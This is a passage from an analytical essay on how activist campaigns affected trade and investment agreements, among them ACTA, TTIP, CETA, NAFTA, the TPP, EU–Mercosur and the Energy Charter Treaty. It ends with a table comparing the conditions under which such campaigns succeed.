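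The comprehensive agreement planned in 1994 would very probably have failed without the activist campaigns, since no Brazilian government had wanted it and the United States would not make the necessary concessions on farm policy. The campaigns' effect on "FTAA lite" is harder to judge. Lula's government had proposed it and might have signed some version, but many of the government's own supporters had collected votes against any FTAA. That would have made even a thin agreement awkward to defend at home, although there is no direct evidence that it decided the outcome.

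### ACTA: a treaty that governments had already signed

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) began in 2006 as talks between the United States and Japan about fake goods and pirated works. The EU, Australia, Canada, Mexico, Morocco, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland later joined the talks. The treaty's common enforcement standards required governments to let courts award damages, let customs officers seize suspect goods, and make deliberate counterfeiting or copyright piracy on a commercial scale a crime, online as well as offline. By negotiating outside the WTO, the parties avoided objections from China and India.

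ACTA's negotiators kept their drafts secret even from parliaments. But according to Farrand's *Lobbying and Lawmaking in the European Union*, some American companies and industry groups, including IBM and Time Warner, could read them as "cleared advisors". WikiLeaks published a first document in May 2008, and digital-rights groups such as La Quadrature du Net, in France, leaked later drafts. The version that the EU released in April 2010 would have extended criminal penalties to copying with no financial motive. The final text covered only activity for commercial advantage. The leaks may have contributed to that change, but they also kept the old wording in circulation. Daniel Caspary, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, complained in DW's *Matter closed* (2012) that much of the misinformation about ACTA came from leaked drafts.

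In December 2009 the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to reject almost any trade agreement. Crespy and Parks describe how digital-rights groups opposed to the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) allied themselves with the Greens, whose parliamentary group had just taken in members of Sweden's Pirate Party. In early 2010 the campaigners complained only about secrecy, which let members from all parties support them, and a large majority of the Parliament demanded the negotiating documents. They lost when the debate turned to ACTA's contents, and in November 2010 the Parliament called the agreement a step in the right direction. By late 2011 the campaigners were disheartened and considering a legal challenge instead. The EU and 22 of its member governments signed ACTA in Tokyo in January 2012, and most observers expected the Parliament to approve it.

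### From the Polish protests to the Parliament's vote

The campaign's prospects improved because of a protest in the United States. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia, Reddit and thousands of other websites shut down for a day to oppose the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have made internet providers block sites accused of piracy. The bill's sponsor postponed it two days later. European users saw the protest too, and many of them then learned that their own governments were about to sign a similar agreement.

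The largest early protests were in Poland. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, had called ACTA a success of Poland's EU presidency. A Facebook page against it drew 100,000 views in less than two days, and 15,000 people demonstrated in Kraków. Under communism the Polish government had used copyright to censor, and many Poles saw the internet as a space of freedom. Members of a small opposition party put on Guy Fawkes masks in parliament. In early February Tusk announced that Poland would not ratify the agreement.

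Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia also halted ratification, and Germany said it would wait for the European Parliament. Slovenia's ambassador to Japan apologised for signing the treaty, describing the signing as an act of "civic carelessness". On 11 February people protested across Europe, including more than 25,000 in Germany.

The Brussels campaigners had the contacts to make use of the first Polish protests, though they had not organised them. European Digital Rights, which had a reputation for expertise, approached the more receptive conservatives. Groups with local supporters concentrated on undecided Social Democrats and Liberals, and La Quadrature du Net built an online tool for calling members of the Parliament. Kader Arif, the French Socialist preparing the Parliament's report on ACTA, resigned from that role and accused the right of rushing the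 treaty through before the public noticed.

The Social Democrats had to be persuaded to oppose ACTA. Members from Italy, Spain and Portugal wanted stronger action against counterfeits that hurt their textile industries, while the Finnish, Austrian and Danish members belonged to parties whose governments had signed it. David Martin, the British Labour member who replaced Arif, helped organise a series of debates to win over the group. Sergei Stanishev, a former Bulgarian prime minister who led the European Socialists, also had a domestic reason to oppose the treaty, because Bulgaria's president supported it. In April the Social Democrats and the Liberals came out against ACTA. Together with the Greens and the radical left, they held about half the seats.

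Five parliamentary committees then advised rejection, including the trade committee by 19 votes to 12 (IPKat (2012)). The Commission had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether ACTA was compatible with the EU treaties. On 4 July 2012, the day of the vote, a conservative member proposed waiting for the answer. A majority refused, and the Parliament rejected ACTA by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. This was the first time the Parliament had used its Lisbon power against a trade agreement. The margin makes ACTA look more unpopular than it was, because a substantial minority abstained in response to the refusal to wait, according to the European Parliament (2012).

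The European Parliament's vote against ACTA kept the EU and its members out, but the other signatories could still go ahead. The agreement needed only six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

The campaign almost certainly caused the EU's refusal. Governments had already agreed on a text and most had signed it, so they were not deadlocked, and business still wanted the treaty. Crespy and Parks point out that the Parliament also wanted to show its strength against the Commission and the member governments. That probably helped the opponents, but the Parliament already had its new power in November 2010, when it endorsed ACTA's general direction. By July 2012 ACTA had become a public issue, which had also led several governments to abandon it.

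### How poorly funded groups beat business

ACTA's supporters included the main German industry federation, the International Chamber of Commerce and the music and film industries. Its opponents had little money and were often badly organised. Dür and Mateo (2014) explain ACTA's defeat as a self-reinforcing process. A few citizen groups drew attention to the treaty. As more people heard about it, more groups joined in, which drew further attention, until politicians decided against ratification.

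Business found it hard to respond in public. Dür and Mateo, in *Interest Group Influence in International Governance*, draw on 80 interviews with groups on both sides, held in five countries and at European level in late 2012 and early 2013. They found that business groups were ill-prepared for campaigns aimed at the public. They were used to persuading officials with technical information, which is of little use when thousands of voters are phoning their representatives. Eliasson (2015), in *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership*, applies the same argument to later trade talks and adds that companies stay silent because a firm that sells to consumers may lose customers, or face a boycott, if people associate its name with an unpopular cause. Citizen groups have the opposite incentive, because they need prominent issues to attract members and donations.

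Dür and Mateo interviewed people after the vote, so some interviewees may have made the campaign sound better planned than it was. Talking to both sides reduces this risk, and the order of events fits Dür and Mateo's account. But that order does not explain why public attention rose sharply in January 2012, after years of effort had produced little. The American blackout and the reaction in Poland probably contributed more to this rise than the campaigners' tactics did.

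Farrand compares ACTA with copyright laws that passed easily. In 2011 the EU extended copyright in sound recordings from 50 to 70 years, although more than fifty academics had signed an editorial against it. Farrand found just 13 stories about the extension in the British press, most of them favourable. BBC News, the Guardian and the Telegraph published 25 stories about ACTA between its announcement and the end of 2011, and 39 between January and July 2012, roughly ten times as many a month. These counts cover only British outlets, and the protests were larger elsewhere, but the contrast supports his argument that industry usually gets its way on copyright when voters are not paying attention.

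Farrand also thinks the victory was narrow, because the protesters had attacked one treaty as a threat to freedom and democracy and had not made voters care about copyright policy in general. After the vote, David Martin said it was not a vote against intellectual property. In May 2013 the Parliament asked for strong protection of intellectual property in the EU's next major negotiation, with the United States.

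### TTIP and the right of investors to sue

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in mid-2013. Most tariffs between them were already low, so the talks mainly aimed to reduce the cost of different regulations, for example by accepting each other's safety standards. European opponents warned that this would let in American chicken washed in chlorine and weaken the rules on genetically modified crops. They also attacked foreign investors' right to sue governments.

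EU countries had already signed about 1,400 investment treaties, many of which included this right, compared with 48 signed by the United States (Eliasson). But TTIP, like the MAI, would have exposed EU countries to claims by companies from another rich country. In 2012 the Swedish energy company Vattenfall had sued Germany over its decision to phase out nuclear power, which gave German campaigners an example from their own country.

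Protests against the clause began in the autumn of 2013. In January 2014 the Commission said it would pause talks on the subject, and that spring it opened a public consultation, which drew nearly 150,000 replies. About 97% came through campaign groups' websites, which offered prepared answers, so the total is better evidence of how well the groups organised than of how many people had studied the question. The Commission still could not ignore the replies, and in 2015 it proposed replacing the tribunals with a standing court of publicly appointed judges, a change similar to one the European Parliament had requested that July.

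Many campaigners rejected the new court too, because it would still give foreign investors a right that domestic companies did not have. Hundreds of groups had joined an alliance called Stop TTIP, which tried to register a European Citizens' Initiative. This is an official petition that the Commission must respond to if it gathers a million signatures. The Commission refused to register it, saying that the procedure did not cover preparations for a treaty. The alliance collected signatures anyway, and almost three and a half million people signed, according to *From Back Rooms to the Street* (Meunier and Czesana, 2019). In 2017, after the talks had stopped, an EU court ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse.

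Public opinion turned against TTIP in only part of Europe. EU-wide support fell from 58% in late 2014 to 53% two years later in Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, and opposition rose from 25% to 34%. Meunier and Czesana cite an estimate that 70% of Germans were opposed, and Eurobarometer found a similar level of opposition in Austria in late 2015. Several hundred thousand people marched in German cities in 2015 and 2016. In France, the centre of the protests against the MAI, people searched for TTIP on Google only a twentieth as often as Germans did.

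Dür (2018), in *How interest groups influence public opinion*, tested campaign arguments in a survey experiment with 6,826 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Those who read that the talks were held behind closed doors became slightly less favourable to TTIP. The effect was the same whether the survey attributed the argument to Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or unnamed opponents, which suggests that the campaigners' arguments could persuade people with no particular attachment to the groups making them. Reading one argument is much less exposure than a three-year campaign provides, so the small effect does not mean that the real campaign had little influence.

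### Whether Trump or the campaign ended TTIP

TTIP was in serious trouble before Donald Trump won the American election in November 2016. That August, Germany's economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said the talks had in effect failed, because 14 rounds had not produced agreement on any of the 27 chapters. The French government said it would ask the Commission to end them. Both governments faced elections in 2017. Gabriel also led the Social Democrats, many of whom disliked TTIP, so he had reasons to exaggerate. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, wanted to continue, and the negotiators held one last round in October.

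Some of the obstacles would have existed without the protests. The Europeans wanted to bid for contracts from American state governments, but Washington was reluctant to make the states allow this. The Americans wanted to sell more farm products and objected to European rules that reserve names such as feta for particular regions. But the campaign had made an agreement harder to reach by shrinking what Putnam calls Europe's win-set. The Commission could no longer accept the old form of investor suits or any visible weakening of food rules, while the American negotiators still preferred the old tribunals and needed gains for farmers to satisfy Congress.

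The EU's negotiations with Japan, which ran from 2013 to 2017, attracted little protest and led to an agreement that took effect in 2019. The contrast with TTIP suggests that protest mattered there, but the two negotiations also differed in other ways. TTIP went further into domestic regulation, and Meunier and Czesana list US involvement among the possible reasons some agreements provoke Europeans and others do not.

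After the election the EU's trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said that TTIP would probably stay in the freezer for some time. In January 2017 Trump withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a similar agreement with 11 other countries, but he never formally abandoned TTIP, and his commerce secretary later said he was open to resuming the talks. European governments showed little interest. By 2018 they were facing new American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and in 2019 they declared the old negotiating mandate obsolete.

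The campaign and disagreements between governments together probably prevented TTIP from being finished under Barack Obama, and Trump's election then removed the best chance of reviving it. If Hillary Clinton had won, negotiators would probably have returned in 2017 to try for a smaller agreement. The campaigners would have had a good chance of defeating it in at least one parliament, but no parliament ever had to vote on an agreement.

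### Wallonia's refusal to sign CETA

The EU's agreement with Canada did reach that stage. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) began in 2009 and drew little attention until opponents of TTIP noticed that CETA also let investors sue governments. They warned that American companies could sue through their Canadian subsidiaries. France and Germany asked for changes to the clause on investor lawsuits after negotiators had finished the text, and in early 2016 Canada accepted a version of the new investment court.

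Under the usual system, the investor and the government each choose one arbitrator, and a third presides. Critics objected that arbitrators who depend on investors for future cases have a reason to favour them. Under the changed CETA, the EU and Canada appoint 15 tribunal members in advance. Neither side in a dispute can choose who hears it, and the loser can appeal. This was a considerable change to a finished agreement, and the EU and Canada probably would not have made it without the campaign.

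The protests also changed who had to approve CETA. The Commission believed the EU could conclude the agreement without national ratification. But in July 2016, under pressure from governments worried about public opposition, it agreed to treat CETA as a "mixed" agreement, which every member state also had to sign and ratify. Belgium's federal government could not sign without the consent of its regions. This allowed Wallonia, the country's mainly French-speaking southern region of 3.6 million people, to block an agreement covering more than 500 million.

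Walloons were more sceptical of trade agreements such as TTIP than other Belgians. In the spring of 2016, 49% of them opposed TTIP and 44% supported it, while in Dutch-speaking Flanders 64% were in favour. The regional samples were small, but the gap was wide. Wallonia's minister-president, Paul Magnette, was a Socialist whose party was in opposition nationally and was losing voters to a party further left. On 14 October 2016 the Walloon parliament voted 46 to 16 against letting Belgium sign CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada. A week later Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks with Magnette. The signing ceremony planned for 27 October did not take place.

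Belgium's governments reached a compromise the same day. The Walloon parliament approved it by 58 votes to 5, and the EU and Canada signed CETA on 30 October. The treaty did not change, but Wallonia got a legally binding statement on how to interpret it, which confirmed that governments could still regulate in the public interest and would not have to privatise public services. The Commission promised stricter rules on the independence of the investment court's judges. Belgium would ask the Court of Justice whether the investment court was compatible with EU law, and could use a safeguard if imports harmed its farmers. Wallonia and other Belgian governments also declared that they did not intend to ratify the investment court in its existing form.

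In 2019 the Court of Justice found CETA's investment court compatible with EU law. The investment court still could not start work until every member state had ratified CETA, although most of the agreement had applied provisionally since September 2017.

Magnette had some independence from the campaigners. The Walloon parliament had been examining CETA for about a year, and he had party reasons to oppose the federal government. But without the campaign, Wallonia would probably have had no veto to use. Many campaigners hoped to stop CETA altogether, while Magnette had asked for guarantees. Once he had them, he had little reason to keep resisting the rest of Belgium and 27 other governments.

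## Campaigns that failed and rules that came back by another route

Wallonia held up CETA for two weeks in 2016, but most of the agreement has applied since September 2017. That outcome is more typical than the defeat of ACTA. Governments signed 44 agreements with investment rules in 2025, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). Anyone who studied only the agreements that collapsed would overestimate what campaigns achieve, because the campaigns that failed also had broad coalitions, foreign allies and large protests.

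### NAFTA and its side agreements

In 1993, American trade unions, Public Citizen, the Sierra Club, Friends of the Earth and family farmers campaigned together against NAFTA, working with allied networks in Canada and Mexico. Ross Perot, who had just won 19% of the vote in a presidential election, attacked the agreement from the right. In June, Public Citizen and its allies won a federal court ruling that the government had to study NAFTA's environmental effects, which could have delayed the agreement for months. An appeals court reversed the ruling in September.

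President George H. W. Bush signed NAFTA in December 1992, and Congress could only accept or reject the text. Bill Clinton, who needed Democratic votes, left the text unchanged and negotiated side agreements with Canada and Mexico. The environmental agreement allowed citizens to complain that a government was not enforcing its own laws, and a commission could publish the facts. The labour agreement listed eleven principles, but only failures to enforce rules on child labour, minimum wages and workplace safety could lead to fines, and none ever did. Foreign investors, by contrast, could claim damages directly from a government.

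These weak agreements were enough to divide the opposition. The National Wildlife Federation, the World Wildlife Fund and several other large environmental groups endorsed NAFTA, while the unions and the Sierra Club still opposed it. Business accepted the agreements because they imposed little burden on it and companies badly wanted access to Mexico. The MAI's negotiators later tried similar concessions, but annoyed business without winning over the critics.

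Clinton won some of the last undecided votes with favours for sugar, citrus and vegetable growers. On 17 November the House of Representatives approved NAFTA by 234 votes to 200. Most Democrats voted against their president, but 132 Republicans supported him. The campaign would have blocked the agreement if 17 supporters had switched their votes. It was probably the reason the side agreements existed, since Bush had signed NAFTA without them.

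### CETA without nine ratifications

Opponents of CETA failed to stop its trade provisions but have so far kept its investment court from opening. The EU can apply the parts of an agreement that fall under its own powers before national parliaments have ratified the whole. The European Parliament approved CETA in February 2017 by 408 votes to 254, which allowed the tariff cuts to take effect, but the investment court still needs national ratification.

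Ten countries had still not ratified CETA in September 2026, according to Euronews' *What is CETA, the EU-Canada trade deal* (2026). By the end of November, nine remained: Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, France, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Hungary's new government had just introduced a bill to ratify, and Ireland was close to doing so (CP24's *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada* (2026)). Canada's ambassador to the EU, Jonathan Wilkinson, told Canadian senators that investor tribunals were still the main sticking point. France also worries about farm imports, and Greece about Canadian cheese sold as feta.

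Among these countries, Cyprus's parliament voted CETA down in 2020, and the French Senate rejected it in 2024 by 211 votes to 44. In 2022 Ireland's Supreme Court ruled that ratification would be unconstitutional unless parliament first changed the law on arbitration. Trade under the agreement continued regardless. Jan Wouters, a professor who also addressed the senators, said that all of CETA could fall if one government gave formal notice that its parliament could not put it into effect. CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026) reports that Wilkinson thought this highly unlikely.

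A government that gave such notice would be ending an agreement its own exporters had used for nine years. Before 2017, CETA would not have existed if a country had failed to ratify it. Now the trade rules would stay in place and only the investment court would be missing, so a parliament can no longer give most of the campaigners what they wanted by not ratifying.

### EU–Mercosur: an agreement split in two

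The EU went further to avoid national vetoes of its agreement with the South American trade bloc Mercosur. The two sides began talks in 1999 and announced a deal in 2019, but it stalled, largely because fires and deforestation in the Amazon made it hard to defend in Europe. In December 2024 they finished a revised version with stronger commitments on climate and forests.

The Commission then divided the result into two treaties. All 27 member states must ratify the full partnership agreement. The interim agreement contains essentially the same trade obligations, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland's application* (2026) explains, but it needs approval only from the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the member governments. A 2017 ruling by the court had made such splits easier by finding that the EU alone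 has authority over most trade matters. The Commission also had a political reason for the split, since a regional parliament had held up CETA in 2016.

EU member governments approved the signing of the EU-Mercosur agreement on 9 January 2026, with France and Poland among those opposed. Farmers had brought tractors to Brussels the month before to protest against competition from producers who can use pesticides banned in Europe. Environmental groups feared that higher beef exports would increase deforestation. On 21 January the European Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. The answer may not come until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026).

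The EU waited for the Parliament's consent before applying any of CETA, but it has applied the interim agreement since 1 May 2026 without waiting for it. Poland sued on 10 May and asked the court to suspend the agreement until it ruled. On 29 September the court's vice-president refused because Poland had offered no concrete evidence of serious and irreparable damage. The main case is still undecided.

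The protests helped win protection for farmers, including safeguards if prices fall by more than 5% and a €45 billion reserve for compensation. Spain's farm organisation ASAJA still considers the competition unfair. Opponents could yet block the agreement. If the court finds it incompatible, it cannot formally enter into force unless the parties change it. But by 2028 exporters on both sides would have had lower tariffs for well over a year, and a reason to defend them.

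### The Trans-Pacific Partnership without the United States

Twelve countries signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in February 2016. It could take effect only if at least six of them, together producing 85% of the group's economic output, ratified it. The United States produced about 60%, so its refusal alone was enough to stop the treaty. President Obama never got Congress to vote on it, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017.

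American unions and NGOs had campaigned against the TPP for years, making it a difficult vote for Democrats, and by late 2015 Hillary Clinton, Obama's former secretary of state, opposed it too. But Obama depended mainly on Republicans, whose leaders had other complaints, including that the treaty protected new drugs from competition for too short a time. The campaign helped to delay the vote until an election in which both main candidates opposed the TPP, though Trump would probably have withdrawn from it without the campaign. In *Did Trump steal our agenda?*, a speech to fellow activists, the Argentine campaigner Ghiotto (2025) concedes that it was Trump who left the TPP and renegotiated NAFTA, and that the movement did not know how to respond.

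The other eleven governments, led by Japan, kept nearly all of the text and lowered the threshold for taking effect to six ratifications. Their version, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, took effect in December 2018. Britain joined in 2024.

The governments suspended 22 provisions, about half of them on intellectual property. The intellectual property provisions would have given biological medicines at least five years of protection from competitors, lengthened patents to make up for delays in approval, and extended copyright to 70 years after an author's death. They also suspended investors' right to bring claims over contracts with a government, but investors can still sue over breaches of the treaty's main protections.

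Health campaigners had attacked the drug provisions for years, but the members suspended them because the United States had left. It had demanded the suspended terms for its drug and film companies, and the other members had accepted them in return for access to the American market. None of the remaining members wanted them. The suspended text is still in the treaty, and the members can agree to restore it if the United States ever returns.

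Part of ACTA also came back this way. The eleven countries kept the TPP's requirement to criminalize commercial-scale counterfeiting and copyright piracy. Six of them had signed ACTA, and they are now bound by an obligation much like one in that treaty, which European protesters had defeated.

### What investors already had when the MAI failed

Governments had been signing bilateral investment treaties long before the MAI collapsed. UNCTAD (2000) counted 385 at the end of the 1980s. UNCTAD's *22 Bilateral Investment Treaties Signed at Sapporo (Japan)* (2000) counts 1,855 at the end of 1999, 130 more than a year earlier, so there were about 1,725 when the MAI talks ended in late 1998. The total passed 2,300 by 2004 and reached 2,865 by the end of 2025.

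Investors' use of these and other investment treaties grew much faster. Five claims were known at the end of 1994. There were at least 160 by November 2004, 92 of them from the previous three years (UNCTAD's *Investor-State disputes and policy implications* (2005)). About two thirds of the 1,463 claims known by the end of 2025 relied on treaties signed in the 1990s.

These treaties already contained many of the MAI's protections, including equal treatment with local companies and compensation for expropriation, and the vast majority let investors sue. A company with a factory in a country covered by such a treaty therefore lost little when the MAI failed.

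Few of the treaties opened markets to companies that had not yet invested, as the MAI was meant to do. UNCTAD finds that 98% of investment agreements signed before 2011 contain protections for investors, but only 9% contain commitments to open markets. Bilateral treaties rarely linked two rich countries, so the campaign also spared most OECD governments from lawsuits by each other's companies. The United States and Canada had already accepted such lawsuits in NAFTA. By late 2004 the United States had faced ten claims, all under NAFTA.

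The figures do not show governments rushing to replace the MAI. The number of bilateral treaties grew by about 149 a year from 1990 to 1998, then by 130 in 1999, and governments signed an average of 119 a year from 2001 to 2005. They would very probably have signed most of these treaties even if the MAI had succeeded, because it would have covered few of the same pairs of countries. Displacement in this case mostly meant that the existing network of bilateral treaties kept growing.

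The failure of the Free Trade Area of the Americas is a clearer case of governments pursuing rules by another route. The United States negotiated instead with willing countries, and in July 2005 the House approved an agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic by 217 votes to 215, despite opposition from unions and NGOs. Twenty years later, that agreement was one of the two treaties that investors invoked most often in new claims. The block did last in Brazil, which had resisted the hemispheric agreement more than any other government and has never ratified a treaty that lets investors sue.

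### Treaties that governments have ended

The bilateral system has also shrunk in places. Third World Network (2018), using UN figures, reported that 2017 was the first year in which more investment treaties ended than were signed. By the end of 2025, governments had ended at least 600 treaties, although 2,661 remained in force. Recent treaties are also narrower. Of those signed since 2021, only 62% protect investors, and 42% provide only for disputes between governments. The EU finished negotiating an agreement with Indonesia in 2025 that protects investors but does not let them sue.

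Campaigners had argued for these changes since the MAI, but governments often acted after being sued. India ended most of its treaties from 2016, after losing one case and facing expensive new ones. South Africa began to withdraw from its treaties after Italian investors challenged its policy of increasing black ownership in mining. EU countries ended more than a hundred treaties with one another because the Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that their arbitration clauses conflicted with EU law. Campaigners supplied criticisms and model clauses, which probably affected the wording of new treaties more than the decisions to end old ones.

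Campaigners have a stronger claim to credit for the EU's exit from the Energy Charter Treaty. The 1994 treaty protects investments in energy, including coal, oil and gas, and Vattenfall used it to sue Germany over its phase-out of nuclear power. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, began campaigning against the treaty in 2018. In July 2021 more than 400 organisations called on governments to leave, according to the European Trade Justice Coalition's *Energy Charter Treaty*. They argued that companies would use the treaty to claim compensation when governments closed fossil-fuel plants. The German company RWE had already filed such a claim that February over the Dutch decision to stop burning coal.

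The Commission wanted to reform the Energy Charter Treaty rather than leave it, but Japan led a group of countries that resisted major changes (CIVICUS Lens' *The Energy Charter Treaty*). In June 2022 the parties provisionally agreed on a revised text. Several EU governments then rejected it because it did too little to support the move away from fossil fuels (*The EU, the Energy Charter Treaty, and sustainability policies*, 2023). The Commission changed its position because too few member states supported the reform. In May 2024 the EU decided to leave, but it allowed member states that wanted to stay to approve the revised treaty. The EU's withdrawal took effect in June 2025.

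*Massive victory against the fossil fuel industry*, by the climate network CAN Europe, claims too much credit for persuading Spain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Luxembourg and Slovenia to withdraw from the Energy Charter Treaty. Italy had left in 2016, before the main campaign. Spain had faced dozens of claims over cuts to its renewable energy subsidies, and Poland's government was then defending its coal mines against EU climate policy. The Court of Justice had also ruled in 2021 that investors from one EU country could not use the treaty against another (Council of the European Union (2025)), which made membership legally awkward.

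But the court's ruling did not require any government to leave, and the governments had a reformed text ready to accept. Several rejected it for the reason campaigners had been giving. Without the campaign, the EU would quite likely have settled for reform.

Even so, the victory is incomplete. The treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a party withdraws, as IISD's *Why Coordinated Withdrawal From the Energy Charter Treaty Remains Essential* points out, so the EU will remain exposed to some claims until 2045. Investors filed three new cases under the treaty in 2025, including one against an EU country by investors from another EU country.

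### Why some blocks last

Whether a block lasts depends partly on whether the remaining governments can go ahead without the one that refused. The eleven Pacific countries could, because cutting tariffs among themselves was useful even without the United States. Sixty-six WTO members also went ahead without the others in 2026, with their ban on digital duties. A refusal lasts longer where access to the absent country was the main reason for the agreement. Without Brazil, a free trade area for the Americas would have offered American exporters little that they could not get from separate deals with its smaller neighbours.

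An agreement can fail even when its remaining supporters could legally proceed, if they have other ways to get what they want. ACTA's other signatories could have brought it into force without Europe, but most of them already had similar laws and could pursue the rest in the TPP. The MAI's supporters could also have continued without France, but bilateral treaties protected companies where they felt most at risk.

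In the 28 years since the MAI failed, no general treaty protecting investors worldwide has replaced it. Campaigners helped to defeat an attempt to start negotiating investment rules at the WTO in 2003, but lack of demand from business has probably done more to prevent such a treaty. The investment agreement that India is keeping out of the WTO's rulebook is milder and would not let investors sue governments.

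## The conditions that separate success from failure

Campaigners tried to stop or change every set of rules in the table below, with very different results. The last column gives an estimate of how much they changed the outcome. These estimates are judgements, and a reader who gives more weight to governments' own interests could reasonably lower several of them.

| Case | Outcome | Who could refuse | Business support | Divisions among governments | Fallback | Public frame | Weight of the campaign |
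|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA, 1993 | Passed with side agreements | US Congress | Strong | Slight | No new access to Mexico | Lost jobs, pollution | Low: the side agreements were weak |
| MAI, 1995–98 | Blocked | France, though others could have continued | Lukewarm | Deep | Bilateral investment treaties | Sovereignty lost to companies | Medium: turned France against even a thin treaty, but the ambitious one was already failing |
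| FTAA, 1994–2005 | Blocked | Brazil, in practice | Brazilian farm exporters saw little gain | Deep | Mercosur, bilateral deals | Annexation by the United States | Low: Brazil resisted before any campaign |
| Seattle, 1999 | No new round until 2001 | Any WTO member | Weak | Deep | Talks on farming and services began anyway | Democracy, labour, environment | Low: aggravated one dispute among many |
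| Medicines declaration, 2001 | Patent rules reshaped | African governments, by refusing a new round | Drug companies opposed the change | Deep | No new round, which the US and EU feared | Patients' lives | High: turned existing bargaining power towards medicines |
| Singapore issues, 2003 | Three of four blocked | Any WTO member | Weak | Deep | Bilateral treaties | Poor countries' freedom to set policy | Medium: strengthened a large bloc, but India could have refused alone |
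| Rest of the Doha Round | Never finished | Any WTO member | Faded | Deep | Existing WTO rules | Poor farmers' livelihoods | Low: governments had their own reasons |
| ACTA, 2012 | EU refused; never took effect | European Parliament | Strong | Slight | Existing national laws | Internet freedom | High: the Parliament had been ready to approve |
| TTIP, 2013–16 | Talks stopped | European Parliament, probably national ones | Strong but quiet | Considerable | Trade at low tariffs | Food safety, companies suing governments | Medium: narrowed what Europe could accept |
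| CETA, 2016– | Mostly in use; investment court changed and not open | Every EU member state | Strong | Slight at first | No tariff cuts, until 2017 | As for TTIP | Medium: changed the court and who had to ratify |
| TPP, 2016–18 | US left; eleven others continued | United States | Strong, with complaints | Slight | Existing trade deals | Lost jobs, costly medicines | Low: Trump would probably have left anyway |
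| Energy Charter Treaty, 2018–25 | EU left | EU governments jointly | Investors were using it | Deep | Some claims possible until 2045 | Paying fossil-fuel companies for climate policy | Medium: governments refused a reform that was on offer |
| EU–Mercosur, 2024– | Trade terms in use | European Parliament, or enough governments together | Exporters for, farmers against | France and Poland opposed | Existing tariffs | Farm livelihoods, the Amazon | Low so far: won safeguards |
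| Ban on digital duties, 2026 | Lapsed | Any WTO member | Strong | Over its length | Members may charge duties | Lost tax revenue | Low: governments had their own reasons |

The campaigns on medicines and ACTA made the most difference, even though both faced companies that cared a great deal about the result. In Seattle, the later Doha Round and the FTAA, business was lukewarm and governments were deeply divided, so the talks were likely to fail anyway. The defeat of an agreement that is easy to defeat is therefore weak evidence of a campaign's influence.

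Six conditions might explain when campaigns succeed. The first three are that one refusal is enough to stop the agreement, its supporters cannot easily go ahead without whoever refuses, and the refuser can tolerate what happens without it. The other three are that governments are already divided, the companies that would benefit are lukewarm, and opponents can describe the agreement in simple terms, as a loss of self-government, health or liberty.

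### Whose consent the agreement needs

Two EU agreements show how much a single veto can matter. CETA needed the signature of every member state, so the Belgian region of Wallonia could hold up the agreement until it got guarantees. The interim trade agreement with Mercosur needed only a qualified majority of governments, and the EU went ahead despite objections from France, which is many times the size of Wallonia.

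The influential campaigns all opposed rules that could not go ahead or continue without the consent of governments or parliaments that campaigners could influence. The cotton campaign had a simple moral case but no such influence over American subsidies. A single veto is neither sufficient for success nor strictly necessary. American campaigners only had to persuade Congress to reject NAFTA, and they failed. No one government could take the EU out of the Energy Charter Treaty, but campaigners helped to persuade several, and the Commission gave up on reform for lack of support.

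Whether an agreement's supporters can go ahead without the party that refused mostly affects how long a block lasts. The TPP was revived without the United States, while the FTAA did not survive Brazil's refusal. ACTA fits this pattern less well. Dür and Mateo count 31 countries that signed it alongside the EU, nine of them from outside the EU. Those nine were more than enough to bring the treaty into force, but only Japan ratified it. The other eight, like the MAI's supporters after France left, had the legal right to proceed but not a strong enough reason.

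### What it costs to refuse

Governments are more willing to reject an agreement when they can tolerate the consequences. Companies kept investing abroad after the MAI failed, and most governments could tolerate leaving Seattle without an agreement. Two years later, a second failure would have put the WTO's future in doubt, and governments compromised. Wallonia also gave way once it had its guarantees and little left to gain by holding out.

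The medicines declaration shows the same condition working in reverse. African governments had bargaining power because the United States and the EU badly wanted to avoid another failed summit. A campaign that wants better terms, rather than no deal, therefore benefits when failing to reach a deal would be hard for the other side to accept.

The lapse of the ban on digital duties fits this pattern less well. The United States turned down a short extension in 2026, although its technology companies had the most to lose if the ban ended. A government can misjudge how much others will concede, so talks can fail even when it would lose a lot without an agreement.

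### Divided governments and quiet companies

Divisions among governments made the MAI and TTIP vulnerable, because negotiators who were already struggling to agree could concede little to protesters. ACTA did not have this weakness, since governments had finished the text and most had signed it. Campaigners against ACTA benefited instead from a division inside the European Parliament, where the Social Democrats were split until the spring of 2012.

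France was similar in 1998, because its prime minister was undecided and depended on a coalition partner that opposed the MAI. An undecided veto holder may therefore help a campaign more than a dispute between governments does, since such a dispute can end an agreement without any protest.

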